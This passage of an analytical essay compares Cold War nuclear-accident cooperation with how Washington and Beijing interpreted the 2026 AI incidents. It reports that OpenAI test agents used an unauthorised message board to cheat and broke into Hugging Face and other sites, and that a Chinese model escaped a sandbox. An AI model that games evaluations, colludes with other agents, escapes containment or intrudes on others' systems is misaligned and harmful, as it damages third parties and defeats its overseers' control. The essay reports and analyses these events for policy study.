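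Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, avoid that problem. The economists Jan Goebel, Christian Krekel, Tim Tiefenbach and Nicolas Ziebarth used them in 2015 to study Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Fukushima made Germans significantly more worried about the environment, and the economists attributed the later fall in worry partly to the decision to close the reactors. Support for the Greens rose across Germany, but in Switzerland and Britain only among people living near reactors. This suggests that German policy followed a real change in public feeling, but it does not explain why the same accident affected Germans more. Germany did already have a large anti-nuclear movement before 2011, much as some American officials had wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before September 11.

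### Cooperation between rivals

Despite the propaganda, the accidents also led rivals to cooperate. *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting*, a report by the British expert John Gittus, records that the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the Vienna meeting that plans for accident notification and emergency response were ready for adoption the next month. Governments adopted two conventions in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. One obliges states to give prompt notice of an accident that could send radiation across a border, which the Soviet Union had failed to do. The other sets out how states can request and provide help.

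Neither convention required the Soviet Union and the West to agree about why the reactor had exploded. Governments wanted to know quickly about any future radioactive cloud, whether they blamed the operators or the design.

A safety delegation from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent two weeks in the Soviet Union. Its leader, Frederick Bernthal, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety* that the Soviets were "going through much the same thing" as the Americans had after Three Mile Island. A Soviet delegation later toured American plants, including Three Mile Island. *Visitors Say Their Own Standards Must Be Improved*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the delegation's head, Alexander Lapshin, said Soviet methods of calculating accident risks had to improve to reach the American level. Lapshin may have been polite because he was a guest,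 but officials gain little at home by publicly admitting that a rival does something better.

In 1989, companies and state bodies that ran nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators at a meeting in Moscow. It sends teams of operators from different countries to review each other's plants. It keeps their reports confidential, so a plant manager can admit a fault without giving a rival government material for propaganda. However, the public cannot check what the reviewers found.

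Joseph Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, argued that the superpowers had learned about nuclear weapons too. He found different degrees of learning about the weapons' destructive power, how to control them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's forces. He argued that this learning had both shaped the rules the two sides followed and grown out of them. The superpowers set up a hotline in 1963, for example, and both signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, while the arms race continued. Both agreements may simply have served each side's interests, but the rivals still cooperated on particular dangers without first settling their wider disagreement.

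Physics helped rival states agree about Chernobyl. Soviet and foreign engineers used the same equations, and INSAG's 1986 review had found no physical process in the accident that was new to safety researchers. Once the Soviet Union released its measurements, foreign analysts could see that its explanation was incomplete. Without an accepted theory of how reactors behave, they would have had to rely on the Soviet delegation's account alone.

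Political change also helped, which limits what the case can show about rivals. INSAG-7 appeared in November 1992, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and nobody had to defend it. The 1987 acknowledgement of the rod problem is better evidence because it came during the Cold War, although Gorbachev was by then encouraging more openness. Disputes over reactor safety returned in the 1990s. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American report described reactors, including some at a plant in Slovakia, as dangerous because of design defects in their emergency cooling systems. Russia's nuclear operator rejected the report as "absolutely groundless", while Russian officials searched for reports of safety problems at American plants.

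Engineers can calculate how much a graphite section adds to a reactor's power, but AI researchers have no comparably accepted way to calculate what a trained model will do in a new situation. The repairs after Chernobyl also applied to reactors that would run for many more years, while developers replace AI models within months. Rivals may therefore find it harder to agree on the causes of AI accidents than on those of Chernobyl, though they could still agree to notify each other of accidents quickly.

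These three disasters are also a biased sample, because they were too large to ignore. Most AI incidents so far have been closer in scale to the 1982 fuel failure or the discovery at Ignalina, which Soviet engineers knew about years before the Chernobyl explosion and did not act on.

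## How Washington and Beijing read the AI incidents of 2026

Like the Soviet engineers who knew about the flaw in the RBMK's control rods, OpenAI had an early warning. In late May 2026, one of its teams saw an AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks by itself) leaving messages for other agents, and agents accessing the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the agents had built a message board. Within a week, the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

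### What the reports established

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it puts on public products. Agents that were stuck on their tasks broke into Hugging Face to look for answers and for information about how the test worked. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved. These dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report.

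METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent investigation on the same day in August. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, OpenAI and the investigators also issued their reports in Chinese. Officials in both countries could therefore read the same detailed accounts.

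That account contains evidence for both hypotheses in the running example. OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then reinforced it. When engineers rebuilt the system that held the message board, the agents had another board working by 8 July. We would expect both findings if the inherent-risk hypothesis were true. But OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Someone who blames operators could point to that choice of tasks, the reduced safeguards and the missed warning in May.

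A suspicious reader also has reason to doubt the account. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and its agreement with the investigators limited them to the agents' behaviour in the attack, almost all of it between 7 and 13 July. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they did not examine its safeguards or check its own report. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. A Chinese official might add that every investigator was American. Even so, the Chinese commentators whom ChinaTalk translated accepted the main facts.

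Summaries can still introduce errors. ChinaTalk wrote in its summary that none of the agents considered what they were doing unethical. But OpenAI published reasoning in which one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and another concluded that it should not do unauthorized harm, although it went ahead after a third agent told it to.

### Readings in China

The first Chinese coverage was mostly about the rivalry with America. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published on 23 July in the state-run Global Times, reported that leading American models had refused to help Hugging Face study the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) that anyone can download and run. Chen Jing of the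 Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the newspaper that the incident had exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI.

On the social media site Weibo, state-led channels promoted hashtags such as "OpenAI lost control of its model". A cybersecurity think tank, Anquan Neican, concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defence. ChinaTalk warns against treating these reactions as Beijing's explicit position, because Chinese media know that nationalism attracts an audience.

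Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, took a different tone on 29 August. Drawing on the reports that OpenAI and the investigators had published three days earlier, it stressed that no human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It asked how developers could detect such behaviour in time and stop agents from amplifying risks by working together. The article described the danger as coming from agents in general and proposed no policy. The change in tone may be a sign that a shared investigation produces more similar readings, but Global Times and Science and Technology Daily are different newspapers with different readers, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

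Chinese security specialists read the accident much as OpenAI did. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute affiliated with the industry ministry, advised organisations to treat every agent as a potential insider threat and to use AI to fight AI. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, wrote in July that a human hacker gives up after several hundred failures, but an agent can keep trying through ten thousand failures until it succeeds. He wanted firm limits on what agents can access, and disclosures that separate confirmed facts from speculation.

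According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, wrote on 13 September that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could pose serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure. His warning applies even if AI stays under human control, because a model that obeys an American hacker would also threaten a Chinese power grid.

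Eric Xu of Huawei doubted that Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating. This is a case of distancing through differencing, although the gap between Chinese and American AI may be real.

### What Chinese officials had already written

Chinese regulators had written about AI escaping human control well before the attack. In September 2024, a safety framework drawn up under China's cyberspace regulator said nobody could rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, along with the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to risks that threaten human survival.

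Framework 3.0 was published in Chinese and English in September 2026. According to The Korea Times, it said that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" and called for vigilance over whether this could exceed human control. Earlier editions had described such acceleration only as a possibility.

The three editions are one of the few records of an official view from both before and after the attack, and the wording became stronger. But the new phrase concerns the speed of AI development, which had been publicly debated all year, and it may have little to do with the Hugging Face attack. The 2025 edition had also gone further than the 2024 one, with no accident of this size in between. If the drafters already thought loss of control fairly likely, Bayesian reasoning predicts that the attack would change their view only slightly, just as the worried government moves only from 0.90 to 0.95 after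 an alarming finding.

President Xi Jinping's language has changed even less. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he said that AI should "always remain under human control". The conference had ended by 23 July, so he probably said this before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. He used much the same words at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November. ChinaTalk judges that Beijing expects cyber threats to reach China eventually but does not yet consider them very urgent.

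### Whether a Chinese model stopped the attack

Many headlines credited GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, with defending Hugging Face. One was China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), but the article reports only that Hugging Face used the model to analyse data from the hack. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that the model had "saved the day".

Hugging Face supports the stronger claim. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack and was "able to contain it very quickly using this model". But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the August reports closely, wrote that he had seen no evidence that open models provided significant defence during the attack. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 mainly to investigate afterwards.

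Both accounts could be true. A company might use a model to work out which passwords an intruder has stolen, then lock the intruder out, which would help contain the damage without fighting off the attack as it happened. Based on the published evidence, the safest description is that GLM-5.2 analysed the attack and that its analysis may have helped contain it.

Hugging Face's logs could probably settle the question, but the answer would be almost no evidence about whether AI is inherently dangerous, because GLM-5.2 would read logs equally well whether or not it is. The American models' refusals are more informative because they show that safety filters can obstruct defenders, but this bears on which safeguards to use. The Straits Times also reports experts' concern that people can modify and redistribute open models with little oversight.

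### Readings in the United States

American officials were also concerned with the rivalry that July. By 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, of stealing from Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. China's foreign ministry replied that politicising technology would hold back AI everywhere. Some Americans disagreed with their officials. Almost 200 companies urged the government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said America had nothing to fear from them.

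President Donald Trump publicly resisted limits on AI for most of the autumn. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. On 20 November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he announced that the two had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". He gave no details of the guardrails, and WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the move as new for him.

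Trump's change of position is the clearest by either president, but it came four months after the attack. By then, technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House cyber director, and his party had suffered setbacks in the midterm elections. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, offers another explanation in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead leaves him freer to approve talks. If so, the announcement may reflect Trump's view of the race more than his view of AI's dangers.

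US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for urgent action to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a far more intelligent system. VOA's report does not connect her demand with the Hugging Face attack, and her view alone does not show what Congress as a whole thinks.

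OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered it as much a failure of alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security. OpenAI locked away the main model, delayed training runs of its most advanced systems, and tightened its controls. Like the Soviet decision to build containment structures, these steps are better evidence of belief than a press release, because they cost money and slowed the company's work. OpenAI also had an interest in an interpretation that spread the blame, and it added that open-source models would soon have comparable abilities.

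Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account of the attack, took a milder view of the agent. It "wasn't trying to break things", he said in Fortune (29 July 2026), but was working out what it could do, somewhat cautiously. Ajeya Cotra, one of the August investigators, was more alarmed, and called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The investigation had not gone as she expected, and few people on either side recorded a change of mind so openly.

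Security specialists found more familiar failings in the same material. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) argued that OpenAI's report exposed significant gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. This reading is close to that of Heidy Khlaaf, who in July had blamed faulty reward functions. People who stress missed warnings may still think the agents dangerous, and IANS also described how the agents had coordinated by themselves.

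### What kind of disagreement each reading shows

The table sorts the readings by whether they concern the facts, what the facts show, or what to do about them, and includes any evidence that the speaker's belief changed.

| Reading | Speaker and date | What it concerns | Evidence of a change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model rescued Hugging Face | Chinese state media, from July | The facts | None about the danger of AI |
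| Agents can do harm that nobody ordered | OpenAI, 26 August | What the facts show | Costly new restrictions on its own work |
| Agents can do harm that nobody ordered | Science and Technology Daily, 29 August | What the facts show | No earlier statement to compare |
| OpenAI mishandled the warnings | IANS, 28 August | What the facts show | No earlier statement to compare |
| American models threaten Chinese infrastructure | Chen Yixin, 13 September | What rivals could do with AI | Unclear |
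| Chinese AI may be too weak to meet such risks | Eric Xu, 2026 | What the facts show | None |
| AI has a self-accelerating trend | Framework 3.0, September | What the facts show | Stronger wording than in 2024 and 2025, cause unclear |
| The two countries need joint guardrails | Trump, 20 November | What to do | A new position, with several possible causes |
| Congress should pause advanced AI | Yassamin Ansari, November | What to do | No stated link to the attack |

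Most of the disagreement is about what the facts show, and the theory suggests that further accidents may help least with that kind of disagreement. The disagreement also does not split along national lines. Zhou Hongyi and OpenAI drew similar lessons from the attack, while American security analysts stressed different lessons from American investigators. An accident could therefore bring the two countries' engineers closer to agreement without doing the same for their security ministries.

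Chen Yixin's warning had an American counterpart in November, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both men could be right. Their claims concern who might use AI against whom, which neither the inherent-risk hypothesis nor the operator-error hypothesis addresses. Evidence that a rival's AI is powerful can make a government more anxious to race even if it also makes the government more worried about accidents.

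### Kimi K3 and an accident of one's own

Xu's argument became testable when a Chinese model escaped a test environment. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, says that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, an isolated computer for testing, at Britain's AI Security Institute. The Korea Times column says K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox during cybersecurity testing, but attributes the finding to Frontier Security, a US-based company. These may be two separate escapes, or one that somebody has misattributed.

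If Chinese models were too weak to cause such trouble, an escape like this should have been rare. Suppose an official gives a probability of 0.7 that Chinese AI is too far behind, and the chance that testers report a sandbox escape within a few months is 0.05 if it is that far behind and 0.5 if it isn't. The report is then ten times as likely if Chinese AI is not too far behind, so the official's probability falls from 0.7 to about 0.19.

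Now suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that the foreign testers are biased, and that biased testers would report an escape half the time whatever the truth. The report then has probability 0.275 if Chinese AI is too far behind and 0.5 if it is not. The official's probability that Chinese AI is too far behind falls only to 0.56, so an official who distrusts the testers can still think, after a reported escape by a Chinese model, that Chinese AI is probably too weak for such risks.

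It is hard to say which of these officials is closer to Beijing's response, because neither article quotes a Chinese official on K3. The models that Chen Yixin named a month later, according to Reuters, were American. Chinese regulators' guidelines of May 2026 would apply to a case like K3's. They require developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. But regulators issued them before the escape, so they cannot show how Beijing reacted to it.

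Some Chinese developers acknowledge the problem. According to the Korea Times column, a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy". The column also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West underestimate China's progress in building AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

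K3's escape is also a weaker test than the Hugging Face attack, because neither article reports that K3 broke into another company's systems or worked with hundreds of other agents. A Chinese official could reasonably treat the escape as a laboratory finding, as many people treated earlier escapes by American models. The accusation of theft had already made K3 notorious in Washington, so officials there could easily take the escape as further evidence against Chinese companies rather than as evidence about AI.

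OpenAI's accident was the American equivalent, and the company changed its conduct within weeks. The White House showed no comparable change for months. This is only one pair of cases, but it suggests that a country's own accident may matter most to the organisation that has to repair the damage, and that its government may learn much less.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Officials from the two countries had begun to discuss AI while their presidents' public positions were still far apart. At trade talks in September, Bessent's team and that of Vice Premier He Lifeng held the two countries' first dialogue on AI, which China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). On the same day, Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human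 control’*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the private talks with Trump's public rejection of limits.

Before the leaders met, American officials had announced plans for a line on which the two countries could report AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September. By the next day, both governments had released their accounts of the outcome. China's foreign ministry said that the leaders had agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-US AI Dialogue", with another exchange in November.

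The White House described nearly the same outcome under a different name. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and kept the old name for the dialogue. The difference is minor, but it shows how each government can describe the same meeting in a way that suits it.

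Bessent said in a speech that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Those exchanges could do more than the channel to reduce disagreement about AI itself, because the two countries could agree in advance on what a test result would mean.

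The channel deals with a narrower problem. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The question is practical because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents also hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal.

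A phone call may not be enough to convince Beijing that an AI incident was an accident. Suppose agents from an American company get into a Chinese power grid, and Beijing puts the probability of a deliberate attack at 0.3. Washington would probably call to deny an attack either way, so the call alone leaves Beijing's estimate at 0.3. If Washington also hands over system logs that it could produce in 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, the estimate falls to about 0.05. The value of a channel between the two governments therefore depends on what evidence they agree to send through it.

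Public statements do not settle how Washington and Beijing read the AI incidents of 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither side had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times before the November meeting, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Legal definitions of an incident already differ between Europe and California, and the definition used would determine which accidents Washington and Beijing hear about.

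Earlier hotlines give reason for caution. When a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line, but Beijing declined the call. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and that contacts remained limited after the two countries agreed to restore it. But the article is mainly about more recent progress: on 2 and 3 November, the two defence departments held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington.

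### What each side said and did

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself.

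VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this military agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, and the two had yet to decide what counted as a major military action. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and that the United States had not yet published its own account. The press reports do not make clear whether the dialogue met separately that month.

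The two governments were less cooperative than their leaders' words suggested. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so Bessent was leading the AI dialogue with China while his department helped limit China's AI.

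| Date in 2026 | Public position | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Trump resists curbs on AI | His officials have already held a first AI dialogue with China |
| 26 September | Both governments have announced a channel for AI incidents | By 17 November, neither has said who will staff it |
| 11 November | Bessent wants prompt warnings and shared testing methods | Five days later, a new rule limits China's access to advanced chips |
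| 19 November | Xi calls for coordination on AI safety | China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the chip rule |
| 20 November | Bessent reports an agreement on military AI | No written statement contains it |

China's conduct is also mixed. Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. But China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, and Roytburg describes Beijing as courting other countries with its open models.

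A government's actions are no better a guide to its beliefs about AI risk than they were to its beliefs after the nuclear accidents. It might limit a rival's chips because it thinks the rival is more reckless or because it wants to win the race. The incident channel is easier to interpret because, like the 1986 nuclear notification convention, it is useful to both governments whatever they think causes accidents. But the convention was a written treaty, and Washington and Beijing have so far published much less. Chan thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

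According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.
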